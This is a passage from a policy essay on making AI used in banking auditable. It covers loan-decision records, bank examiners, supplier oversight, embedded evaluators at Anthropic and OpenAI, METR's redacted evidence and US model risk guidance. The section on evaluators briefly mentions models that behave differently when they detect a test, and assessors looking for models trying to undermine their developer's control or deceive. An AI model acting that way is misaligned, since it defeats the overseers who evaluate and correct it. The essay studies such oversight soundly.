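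The provider of a general-purpose model may fall outside the act. A company counts as a developer if it designs or markets a component for use in such decisions, but not if someone else builds its component into a decision system without the company's actual knowledge. A lender that wants version records from OpenAI or Anthropic would be safer asking for them in its contract.

### A refused loan and a retired snapshot

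Suppose a woman applied to a bank for a $15,000 personal loan in June 2025. The bank's software collected her payslip, her bank statements and the relevant page of its lending policy, and sent them to a hosted model with the bank's instructions. The model's output listed her income as $4,200 a month and her debt payments as $1,950, and recommended refusal because the policy capped debt payments at 43% of income. A loan officer agreed, and the bank's notice gave the reason as excessive obligations in relation to income.

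In December 2026 she complains that her income was really $5,000, which would have put her under the cap:

$$\frac{1{,}950}{4{,}200} \approx 46\% \qquad\qquad \frac{1{,}950}{5{,}000} = 39\%$$

The provider has since retired the model snapshot, so the bank can't rerun the request on it. But Regulation B requires the bank to keep her application and the information it used until the 25-month retention period ends in July 2027.

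Few banks would have used a language model this way in mid-2025. About six months earlier, Crisanto and colleagues found that banks and insurers were still cautious about using generative AI in high-risk activities. A bank that did use a model this way could have kept everything in the first six rows of this table.

| Evidence | Who can hold it | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| The application, payslip and statements | The bank | Whether the model misread her income |
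| Retrieved documents, as they stood that day | The bank | Whether the model received the right policy |
| The bank's own instructions and settings | The bank | What the bank asked the model to do |
| The full output | The bank | What the model reported and recommended |
| Version name, time and request number | The bank | Which of the provider's records to ask for |
| The reviewer's name, decision and corrections | The bank | Who approved the refusal, and whether they changed anything |
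| The snapshot's weights | Only the provider | How the model would respond to the same request now |
| Hidden instructions and filter settings | Only the provider | Whether the provider added to or blocked anything |
| Routing, precision and software versions | Only the provider | Whether a fault could have affected the answer |
| The model's complete hidden reasoning | Only the provider, if anyone | What text the model generated before its answer |

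The bank needs to store the text of the retrieved documents. If it stored only a link to its lending policy and changed the cap in 2026, the link would lead to the revised policy instead of the one used in the decision. The bank should also store the model version name from the response, not just the alias in the request.

The bank can investigate the complaint by checking the payslip, without using the retired snapshot. If the payslip shows $5,000, the model misread it, the loan officer missed the error, and the bank should reconsider the application. If it shows $4,200, the bank's figure was right.

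If the bank had asked the model only whether to lend, and the model's output had been that the applicant's overall profile was too risky, the bank would have no specific reason to give her, even if it had saved every item in the table that was available to it. The model's explanation of its output would not be a reliable substitute. It is safer to have the model extract facts from the documents and have the bank apply a written rule to those facts to make the decision. The rule then supplies the reason, and a person can check the facts against the documents.

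The provider's records matter if the bank suspects a fault. If the refusal had happened in late August 2025, when Anthropic was misrouting some requests, a bank using Claude could have sent Anthropic the request number and asked whether hers was one of them. The bank would have got an answer only if Anthropic had kept the routing records and was willing to check them.

### Replaying a decision or accounting for it

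Replaying a decision means running the same input through the same system and checking whether it produces the same output. Accounting for a decision means showing what information the decision-maker had, which rule applied, who approved the result and whether the evidence justified it. Banks have always had to account for decisions without being able to replay them. An examiner can't have a loan officer who has left the bank make an old decision again, but can read the file.

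Replaying a hosted model's decision depends on the provider. Anthropic announced in November 2025 that it would preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, with few exceptions. The commitment is voluntary and doesn't give customers access to retired models. To try to reproduce an answer exactly, Anthropic would also need the old serving software and hidden instructions, and the answer could still vary.

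Repeated runs can still be informative while the snapshot is available. Suppose the bank sends the applicant's documents 100 times before the retirement date, and the model recommends refusal 90 times. The estimated refusal rate is 90%, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{100}} = 0.03,$$

so the true rate is probably between 84% and 96%. The recommendation she got was typical. If the rate had been 55%, the bank would have learned that the recommendation was close to a coin toss, and that a person should look at her case again. The bank could also change one fact at a time, such as her income, to see which ones affected the recommendation. It can't run these tests after retirement, so it should test a sample of past refusals during the provider's notice period, or when it makes the decisions.

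Juneja and Sane argue that regulators should stop using replicability as the standard for AI in banks. Models change, behave probabilistically and belong to other companies, so a regulator that insists on replication will either fail to get it or discourage banks from using AI. Banks might also choose the models that are easiest to document over the ones that work best. Juneja and Sane want regulators to judge outcomes instead, which leaves each bank free to find the cheapest way of achieving them. But they think this works only if people can observe the outcomes, attribute them to a cause, and reverse or compensate for any harm. Because this depends on how a bank builds its AI system, they want regulators to require banks to build systems that meet these conditions.

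Juneja and Sane illustrate this with debt collection. A bank uses a model to choose which overdue borrowers get an expensive phone call from an employee and which get automated messages. The model keeps adjusting itself to recover more money per rupee spent. Its overall success rate could rise while one group of borrowers gets fewer calls and does much worse, and a quarterly review might miss this until it had affected thousands of accounts. They propose that the bank record the model version, the action, the borrower's group and the result for every decision, and leave a small share of accounts on the old method for comparison. The bank could then see the gap as it opened, trace it to a particular version and switch back the same day.

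This is a better standard for hosted models than replication, which customers mostly can't achieve. It also fits the broker-dealer rule on changed systems, under which a record of the settings can replace a rerun. But two of the three conditions are harder to meet when the model belongs to a provider. A bank may wrongly attribute a change in outcomes to a version name when the routing or the hidden instructions changed instead. The bank can also switch back to the old version only while the provider still offers it. To be sure of a fallback, it would need an open-weight model or a method that doesn't use a language model.

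Reversing a decision can also come too late. The bank can reopen the application from June 2025, but the applicant may already have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate. Monitoring of groups will also not find an isolated error like a misread payslip, which shows up only when somebody checks the individual file. Juneja and Sane partly address this by proposing that the bank tell each rejected customer the reason and what would have had to be different. In June 2025, the bank could have told this applicant that it had recorded her income as $4,200 and would have accepted about $4,535, and she could have corrected the figure at once.

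The record of human review needs to include more than the reviewer's name. Juneja and Sane point out that someone who approves a thousand recommendations a day isn't really overseeing the model, and suggest measuring how often reviewers depart from its recommendations. A thousand approvals in an eight-hour day leaves about 29 seconds for each, too little time to compare a payslip and several bank statements with a summary. If the bank records when the reviewer opened the file and what they changed, an examiner can judge whether the review was real.

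### Keeping records and deleting them

The file that protects the applicant also contains her salary, her debts and months of her spending. The longer it is kept, the more time thieves have to steal it and staff have to misuse it. EU data protection law allows an organisation to keep personal data only as long as its purposes require, and gives people a right to have data erased. That right does not cover data that EU or national law requires the organisation to keep, or data needed for legal claims. A European bank can therefore usually refuse to erase a credit file during the compulsory retention period. It will find it harder to justify keeping a second copy of every prompt indefinitely in case the copies are useful to its engineers.

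Bank statements can also reveal things that a lender is not allowed to consider, such as donations to a church. Regulation B lets a lender keep such information if it did not specifically ask for it, but restricts its use in the decision. A complete record of the prompt would prove that the bank sent the information to the model. Deleting the prompt would hide the problem and could break the retention rule. The bank would do better to remove such details before sending the request, and to keep both the original document and the version the model received.

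Providers have good reasons to delete quickly. OpenAI has usually deleted the text of API requests after 30 days, and some customers can arrange for it to store none. In May 2025 a US court hearing the New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve outputs it would otherwise have deleted, including some that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, and the obligation ended that September. A general duty on providers to keep every prompt for several years would create the same privacy problem permanently, and for far more people.

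The bank and the provider can avoid most of this conflict by keeping different records. The bank already has to hold the applicant's documents, so it can keep the text. The provider can file technical details by request number, including the model snapshot, software version, routing and version of any hidden instructions. These details contain little personal data and take up far less space than the text. In a dispute, the request number links the two sets of records.

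A bank can also delete text without losing the ability to show that it hasn't tampered with the rest. It calculates a hash of each record $r_t$, the same kind of code that hardware attestation uses, and combines it with the code for all the earlier records:

$$h_t = H\big(h_{t-1} \,\|\, H(r_t)\big)$$

$H$ is the hash function and $\|$ means joining two codes. When the retention period ends, the bank deletes $r_t$ but keeps $H(r_t)$, so an auditor can still verify the whole chain. Each record should include a long random number that the bank deletes with it, because otherwise someone could guess a deleted record's contents and check the guess against the hash. The bank could still rewrite its records and recalculate the chain, so it needs to regularly give the latest code to an outsider, such as its auditor.

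## Inspection: who may look inside a bank or an AI provider

A bank's records protect a loan applicant only if someone outside the bank can demand to see them. Bank examiners can, and they decide what to look at, whereas a published report contains only the required information. Companies that host AI models face far less inspection, and most of it takes place by agreement.

### How examiners inspect a bank

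By statute, OCC examiners can look into all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. They can read loan files, emails and board minutes. Anyone who corruptly obstructs an examination can go to prison for up to five years. The other US bank regulators and the European Central Bank have similar access to the banks they supervise.

Examiners mostly work by sampling. To check a bank's business loans, for example, they pull some of the files, judge whether each borrower is likely to repay, and compare their judgement with the grade the bank gave the loan. If the two often differ, the examiners look at more files and can press the bank to set aside more money for losses.

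A US bank gets a full on-site examination at least once every 12 months, or every 18 months if it is fairly small and in good condition. Supervisors monitor the largest banks continuously. The OCC bases teams of examiners at them, and in 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people assigned to each of the eight largest banking groups. These teams mostly read the bank's internal reports, some of which arrive daily, and regularly meet its managers. UK supervisors do similar work mainly from their own offices, so the right to ask questions probably matters more than being based at the bank.

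US examiners rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5 on capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk (CAMELS). A poor overall rating raises the bank's deposit insurance premiums and brings more frequent examinations. Examiners write up serious problems as "matters requiring attention", which the bank has to fix. If it doesn't, the agency can order it to fix them, fine it or remove its executives.

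The agencies that examine banks publish most formal orders but keep ratings and examination reports secret, and a bank may not reveal its own rating. Secrecy encourages managers to be candid and reduces the risk that a bad rating will start a run. It also means the public relies on examiners whose reports it can't read. People can accept this mainly because insurance protects most depositors if the examiners are wrong, and the examiners can force a bank to act.

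Uninsured depositors have less protection. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks had. The companies that kept their payroll money there could not have known about any of them.

### The August 2026 rule

On August 27, 2026, the OCC and the FDIC adopted a joint rule that limits what their examiners can demand. In a bulletin issued that day, the OCC (2026) told examiners to put material financial risks ahead of concerns about "policies, process, documentation, and other nonfinancial risks".

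Under the rule, an examiner can issue a matter requiring attention only for a violation of a banking or banking-related law, or for a practice that departs from generally accepted standards of prudence and threatens the bank's finances. The practice must have materially harmed the bank already, be reasonably likely to do so if it continues, or pose a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. For anything less serious, the examiner can make a "supervisory observation", which the bank is free to ignore. Examiners may not ask for a plan to address an observation or track whether the bank responded.

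Suppose an examiner finds that a bank uses a hosted model to prepare loan decisions but never records the model version. Before the rule, the examiner could have treated this as a documentation weakness and required the bank to correct it. Now the omission probably merits only an observation, unless it also violates a law such as Regulation B's record-keeping requirements. Missing version records could harm many applicants without materially damaging a large bank's finances.

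The rule has a reasonable purpose. Supporters of such changes argue that examiners at Silicon Valley Bank spent too much effort on process while the bank's bond losses grew. But process failures often come before financial ones, so an examiner who has to show likely financial harm may act later. The rule doesn't bind the Federal Reserve, but for banks under the OCC and the FDIC, it weakens one of the main reasons to follow non-binding guidance, which was that an examiner might otherwise object.

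### How supervisors reach a bank's suppliers

Under the US Bank Service Company Act of 1962, federal agencies can examine services that a supplier performs for a bank as if the bank performed them on its own premises, so a bank can't escape supervision by outsourcing its work. The act covers clerical, bookkeeping, accounting, statistical and similar work. Using a hosted model to summarise complaints or loan files would plausibly qualify, although the act was written for services such as cheque sorting.

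The agencies use this power mainly on large processors of payments and accounts. In 2019 Federal Reserve examiners reportedly visited an Amazon data centre in Virginia. Banks that use an examined supplier can obtain part of the resulting report, but other customers, such as US insurers, can't, because the act protects banks.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers insurers as well as banks, has applied since January 2025. It lets the European Banking Authority and its counterparts for insurance and securities markets designate technology suppliers as critical to the financial sector. They consider how many institutions depend on the supplier, how important those institutions are, and how hard the supplier would be to replace. One of the authorities then becomes the supplier's lead overseer and can demand information, inspect the supplier's premises and make recommendations.

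If a supplier refuses to cooperate with an inspection, the overseer can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of refusal, for up to six months. A company with turnover of €36.5 billion a year, or €100 million a day, could be fined up to €1 million a day, or about €180 million in total.

The overseer can't fine a supplier for rejecting a recommendation. The supplier has 60 days to say that it will comply or explain why it won't. As a last resort, national supervisors can order banks and insurers to stop using the service until the supplier deals with the risk. That would put great pressure on the supplier, but it would also disrupt the institutions the law is meant to protect.

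The United Kingdom has a similar regime under a 2023 statute. The Treasury designates critical suppliers, and the financial regulators can then make rules for them and give them direct orders. Regulators have been able to use these powers since January 2025, but by early 2026 the Treasury had not designated any suppliers, and a parliamentary committee was pressing it to designate major AI and cloud companies.

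The first DORA list, published in November 2025, named 19 suppliers. They included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all sell access to hosted models, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. So when a European bank uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock, the company that provides the servers is on that list but the company that trained the model is not. US agencies don't publish a list of the suppliers they examine, and they appear not to have announced any examination of OpenAI or Anthropic.

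### Reports that many customers can share

Thousands of customers can't each send inspectors to the same supplier, so suppliers commission one report and show it to all of them. The most common kind for technology companies is a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accounting firm assesses a company's controls. The American Institute of CPAs, the professional body for US accountants, sets the criteria, which cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. For a Type 1 report, the auditor assesses the design of the controls on one date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, usually three months to a year.

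OpenAI and Anthropic both offer Type 2 reports to business customers, normally under a confidentiality agreement. The reports are useful evidence because the auditors see internal records that customers can't. But each company pays its auditor, writes the description of its own system and chooses which criteria to include beyond security, which is compulsory.

The security criteria cover changes to software. An auditor might sample these changes and check that someone tested each one and an authorised person approved it. The edit that limited the length of Claude Code's answers in April 2026 could have passed such a check, because Anthropic made it deliberately and its evaluations at the time hadn't shown the decline in quality. An auditor can confirm that a company followed its procedure without knowing whether the changes made the answers worse.

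If a provider stated in its system description that a snapshot's weights and precision stay fixed, the auditor could test that statement as part of the same report.

The FDIC wants to create a standards body for companies that serve banks. Clark Hill's *The FDIC Looks to Establish Standards-Setting Body for Bank-Third Party Partnerships* (2026) describes a draft plan from July 21, 2026. The Banking Innovation Standards Development Organization, or BISDO, would write standards that meet the regulators' expectations for third-party risk management. Independent assessors would evaluate suppliers against those standards, and banks could look up certified suppliers in a public registry. BISDO would keep monitoring suppliers after certification.

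The draft explicitly includes products built around models, so a hosted model service could presumably apply. Small banks would gain the most, because they have few staff to investigate suppliers and little power to make large ones answer questions. Certification would be voluntary, and a bank could still use an uncertified supplier. Clark Hill, a law firm, asks whether it will become compulsory in practice, who will pay for it after the FDIC's initial funding, and whether the body will have enough expertise to assess new technology. Unless the standards cover silent changes, a certified supplier could still change its model without telling the banks that use it.

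### Evaluators inside AI companies

AI developers had worked with outside testers for years, but mostly gave them nearly finished models to test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why this misses a lot. A model can cause harm while the developer is still training it or using it internally. The danger also depends on the company's procedures and monitoring, and some models behave differently when they detect a test. The argument is sound, though Apollo, which tests models for deception, sells this kind of expertise.

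In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, and cited the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, describes the arrangement. Six people from METR received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic encouraged its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. It can't veto METR's reports, but it can remove information in categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

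These terms are a clear improvement on earlier ones. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a pilot in which any of the four participating companies could withdraw at any point and redact anything that was not public. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed their review for METR altogether, though it did not use the veto and made no redactions.

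OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-level access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 16, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each has a narrower task than METR has at Anthropic. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine OpenAI's control over them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the tests OpenAI uses to detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

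NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the programme appears much more restrictive than Altman promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees but welcomes the choice of assessors and the fact that OpenAI acted voluntarily. Apollo secured the right to explain publicly what limits OpenAI placed on its work. A narrow review that discloses its limits can be more useful than a broad one that doesn't, because readers know how much weight to give it.

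The table compares these arrangements with bank examination.

| | US bank examiners | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Statute | Agreement with Anthropic | Agreements with OpenAI |
| Scope | All the bank's affairs | Risks, incidents and safety practices | An agreed topic for each assessor |
| What the public can read | Most formal orders, but no ratings or examination reports | METR's reports | The assessors' reports |
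| What the company can remove | Nothing, since the agency controls its own reports | Agreed categories, under the October terms | Confidential information; OpenAI can also ask for a delay |
| Power to order a remedy | Yes, with fines | None | None |

AI companies also made voluntary commitments in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which they signed in September 2026. According to Reuters, the White House said on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed under the accord to hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so the companies will have to choose auditors before those standards are settled.

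### Who pays, and who can end the arrangement

METR takes no payment from Anthropic, but Anthropic gave it free tokens for its work. Anthropic does pay another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, and that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluators. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is too large to depend on one client, but it also helps businesses deploy AI, so it has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with developers. In 2000, Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's accounts, earned $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from other work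 for it.

A company can pay for its own inspection without making it unreliable. The OCC gets most of its money from fees on the banks it supervises, but it sets those fees, and a bank can't refuse to pay because it disliked an examination. However, a bank can sometimes change supervisors by changing the type of licence it holds. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide moved from the OCC to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which many considered more lenient. Congress abolished that agency after the financial crisis.

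Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that comparing METR to bank supervisors is seriously misleading. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges believes that accountants with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. He adds that free tokens are worth money, that METR told the press it had only about 35 employees, and that Anthropic can end METR's access at any time.

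The last point is the most serious, because better staffing or stricter conflict rules wouldn't fix it. Gyges overstates the contrast in one respect, since examiners can't imprison bankers and must refer suspected crimes to prosecutors. Despite its ties, METR also reported that Anthropic's August risk report understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research, but Anthropic could tolerate that finding. A report that threatened a major product launch would be a much harder test of the arrangement, and a bank in that position could not tell its examiners to leave.

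### METR's redacted evidence

METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report shows how much the public gains from an inspector with inside access. METR read a private version of the report before writing its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic, in the private version, called it plausible that AI had more than doubled the speed of the company's research, which no outsider could have learned from published documents.

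Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's own estimate, which took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks and involved about fifteen interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, but said it would not be surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

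In the public part of the evidence, the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined benchmark rose 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Readers cannot tell from these figures alone whether the true rate was closer to one or two times the earlier rate.

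METR had more evidence, but it states in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any information that wasn't public, a much wider right than the one it announced in October. METR listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing.

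The chair of a UK parliamentary committee then asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026) replied for the company on December 4 in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. She said Anthropic would not give the committee the full report or the redacted information, because it was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. She also wrote, "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work."

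Anthropic's reason deserves some weight, since publishing research methods that speed up AI development could add to the danger METR was investigating. Bank examiners disclose even less, and a parliamentary committee would not normally see their files on a particular bank either. But a bank regulator can demand the evidence and act on it, and most depositors are insured if it fails to act. METR can only publish its findings, so each redaction limits the only influence it has.

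METR's assessment only partly meets the definition of auditability used here. METR could analyse internal data itself instead of relying on Anthropic's summaries, but the data still came from Anthropic. Bank examiners also start with the bank's own ledgers, but they can check those ledgers against records held by borrowers and other banks, and a banker who falsifies a ledger to deceive examiners commits a crime.

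### Proposals for regular audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a profession of private auditors with deep access to the leading AI companies. The auditors would check companies' claims about safety and security and compare their practices with recognised standards. They would give boards and sometimes regulators the full report, and publish a summary or redacted version. Several of the paper's authors work at METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, organisations that might well do such audits.

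The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much an audit establishes. AAL-1, which Brundage and colleagues considered the best existing practice in January 2026, is a time-limited audit of one system, relying heavily on information from the company. An AAL-2 audit covers the whole organisation, with more internal access and less reliance on the company's statements. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, but think AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. METR's work at Anthropic seems to be moving towards AAL-2. At AAL-4, auditors would monitor the company continuously and could rule out significant deception.

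This would help customers of hosted models more than the current evaluations do. METR and OpenAI's assessors concentrate on severe risks, and the insurer could not learn from their announced work whether its complaint summaries have become worse. Brundage and colleagues say auditors should also cover unreliable performance. They want automated monitoring of "API behavior" and "configuration drift", and want an audit's conclusions to expire when the facts behind them change. An audit of Anthropic's servers in July 2025 would have been out of date by August 5, when the misrouting began.

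Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that auditing is the right starting point. She works at METR but writes in a personal capacity. She argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify, and that nobody has a settled method for measuring the risk. She concludes that outside investigators should focus on producing evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Publication would also let other scientists judge the investigators, and make it harder for a company to benefit from hiring a friendly one.

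Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) instead has developers make explicit safety claims, which evaluators try to verify or disprove. Cotra is probably right about the largest risks, where a formal audit could give false confidence, but claims about model versions are much more specific. An auditor can report whether a claim such as "These weights have not changed since January" is true without revealing the weights.

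### The case for a standing supervisor

A government could also give AI providers their own supervisor, and the EU has taken a step in that direction. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model when a provider's documents aren't enough to determine whether it complies, or when the Commission needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access to the model through an API or to its source code, appoint outside experts, and ultimately restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market. These powers resemble an investigator's more than a resident examiner's, because the Commission uses them when it has a particular question.

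Continuous supervision suits industries that change quickly and are hard to understand from standard reports. A company can prepare for an annual inspection or design its behaviour around a fixed form, but supervisors who can ask anything at any time are harder to prepare for. Hosted models also change between inspections, and inspectors who visited once a year would almost certainly have missed Anthropic's routing fault of August 2025.

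The cost would be manageable because only a few companies develop the most advanced models. Eight teams of 15 to 20 people, the number the Federal Reserve used in 2014, come to between 120 and 160 staff. The companies could pay for them through compulsory fees, as banks do.

Close contact creates a risk of regulatory capture, in which supervisors come to serve the interests of the companies they oversee. They may hope for better-paid jobs there, or adopt the outlook of people they see every day. OCC examiners worked inside Wells Fargo while its employees opened millions of accounts that customers had not authorised. The agency's review found that examiners had learned in 2010 of 700 internal complaints about sales practices and had not followed them up properly. Bank supervisory agencies try to limit capture by rotating staff and by making senior examiners wait a year before they join a bank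 they supervised. An agency supervising AI companies would need similar rules, and probably stricter ones, since those companies can offer very high pay.

Companies can also hide things from a resident supervisor. Even a large team has to rely on material that the company has selected and summarised, and employees can discuss sensitive matters in person, leaving no record. This weakens every form of inspection, but less so when the inspector can demand the underlying data.

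Expertise is a harder problem because AI evaluators are still working out what to measure, while bank examiners learn from long-established definitions of capital, default and loss. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about both the state of the science and evaluators' independence. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors partly to avoid depending entirely on governments for the necessary skills.

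A supervisor could start with tasks that don't require rare expertise. For example, an inspector could check that a snapshot has stayed fixed by comparing the hash of the weights in service in January with the hash in June, then reading the deployment log for changes in precision or hidden instructions. An ordinary technology auditor could learn to do this if the provider had kept the log and the inspector had a right to see it.

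## When a bank buys a model it cannot inspect

No public authority makes such checks on hosted models yet, so a bank that uses one has to test it with whatever access it has, and the bank remains responsible for the results. If a hosted model misreads a payslip and the bank wrongly refuses a loan, the applicant's complaint is against the bank, even if the provider caused the error. McKenzie (2026) warns in *Banks are outsourcing their AI strategies to their vendors* that banks are becoming accountable for decision-making systems they did not design and have no real insight into.

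Banks already use model risk management for the quantitative models they rely on and third-party risk management for their suppliers. A hosted model seems to need both. But in April 2026 US regulators left language models out of their guidance on model risk, and they are now rewriting their guidance on suppliers.

### How a bank validates a model

Validation means finding out whether a model performs as expected and where it fails, usually before the bank first uses it. The *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve issued with the two other US bank agencies, describes three parts of validation: conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring.

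Take a scorecard that predicts which borrowers will default. To assess its conceptual soundness, a validator reads the developer's documentation and asks whether the factors make sense and whether the data resemble the bank's current applicants. For outcomes analysis, the validator compares predictions with events. If the scorecard gave each of 1,000 borrowers a 2% chance of default, about 20 should default, with a standard deviation of

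$$\sqrt{1{,}000 \times 0.02 \times 0.98} \approx 4.4.$$

Forty defaults would be far more than chance could explain, unless something like a recession had hit all the borrowers at once. Monitoring means repeating such comparisons as the bank's products, customers and markets change.

Bank regulators call the attitude behind this work "effective challenge". It requires people with the expertise to criticise the model, the independence to do so objectively, and enough standing in the bank to get problems fixed. A validator whose bonus depends on the head of lending may lack the independence, and a junior analyst whom nobody listens to lacks the standing.

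Now suppose the bank uses a hosted model to read applicants' payslips and report their income. Conceptual soundness is the hardest part to assess, because the bank can't see the training data or most of the design choices. For some models, the agencies accept that comparison with other models may be more practical than a study of the theory. The bank could send the same payslips to a second provider's model. Whenever the two report different incomes, at least one is wrong, so

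$$e_1 + e_2 \ge d,$$

where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the models' error rates and $d$ is the share of payslips on which they disagree. If they disagree on 4%, at least one model has an error rate of 2% or more. Agreement is weaker evidence, since both models may misread the same smudged digit.

Outcomes analysis is easier, because an employee can check each reported income against the payslip. If the employee finds no errors in $n$ payslips, the highest error rate $p$ that is still plausible at 95% confidence satisfies

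$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Even if a model reads 300 payslips without a mistake, its true error rate could still be 1%. At that rate, a bank with 50,000 applications a year would get 500 wrong incomes. To bring that upper limit down to one in 10,000, the bank would need about 30,000 payslips without a mistake. If the bank used the model for lending decisions, it could not check the refusals, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

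These results apply only to the service that the bank tested. The bank therefore has to monitor for changes in its applicants and also use tests like those that Gao and Chauvin and their colleagues developed to detect unannounced changes in the service.

Effective challenge is also limited to the bank's own use of the model. The bank's validators can have a prompt rewritten, add a human check or stop the bank from using the model. But they have no authority over OpenAI or Anthropic, so they can't make either company fix a fault in the weights or remove a hidden instruction.

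### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

The OCC and the Federal Reserve set out these ideas in April 2011, in guidance best known by its Federal Reserve letter number, SR 11-7. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the FDIC adopted it in 2017. Under SR 11-7, regulators expected banks to review each model at least once a year and to validate material changes. In 2025 the OCC told small local banks not to read the guidance as requiring annual validation.

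The 2011 guidance said that a bank should get evidence from a model's supplier of how it had developed and tested the model. The supplier should keep monitoring the model's performance and disclose the results to its clients. If the supplier kept its code secret, the bank should rely more on comparisons with other models and on sensitivity analysis, which means changing one input and seeing how the output responds. The bank should also plan for the supplier ending its support for the model. All of this would suit a hosted model, although nobody had hosted models in mind in 2011.

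On April 17, 2026, the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2. The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It defines a model more narrowly, as a complex method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into "quantitative estimates". The part on suppliers is much shorter. The agencies acknowledge that a bank may not receive a supplier's code, data or methodology, but say the same principles apply. Sound practice still includes understanding how the supplier designed the model and what data it used, then monitoring whether the model stays accurate. The agencies dropped the expectation that suppliers report to their clients and the advice to plan for losing the model. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell describes the expectations for suppliers' models as "streamlined".

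SR 26-2 also has less force than SR 11-7 had. Neither document was binding, but examiners criticised banks for departing from SR 11-7. The agencies now state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". They can still act if poor control of models leads a bank to break the law or operate unsafely, though the joint rule of August 2026 has made it harder for OCC and FDIC examiners to establish that a practice is unsafe.

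The third footnote is the most important part of the guidance for hosted models. It excludes generative AI, which includes language models, and agentic AI, meaning systems that take actions such as sending a payment, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". It leaves banks to choose suitable controls for these systems through their own risk management. The guidance still covers other kinds of AI, such as a neural network that scores credit card transactions for fraud.

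In the safer design from the example of the refused loan, the language model only extracts facts and the bank applies a written rule. The guidance covers neither part. The footnote excludes the language model, and the definition of a model excludes the rule because it is simple software with no statistical theory behind it. Yet the guidance does cover a short scorecard that an examiner could recalculate by hand. A model that summarises complaints would probably be outside the guidance even without the footnote, since a summary isn't a quantitative estimate.

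When the agencies issued SR 26-2, they said they planned to publish a request for information "in the near future" on how banks use AI, including generative and agentic AI. Such a request asks the public for evidence and often comes before new guidance. It was still at the planning stage in May 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's *OCC report signals AI governance guidance is on the horizon* (2026), and there is no clear sign that the agencies have published it since. Goodwin also reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, has called for an assessment of whether existing guidance on AI is "fit for the future".

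### What OCC examiners may ask

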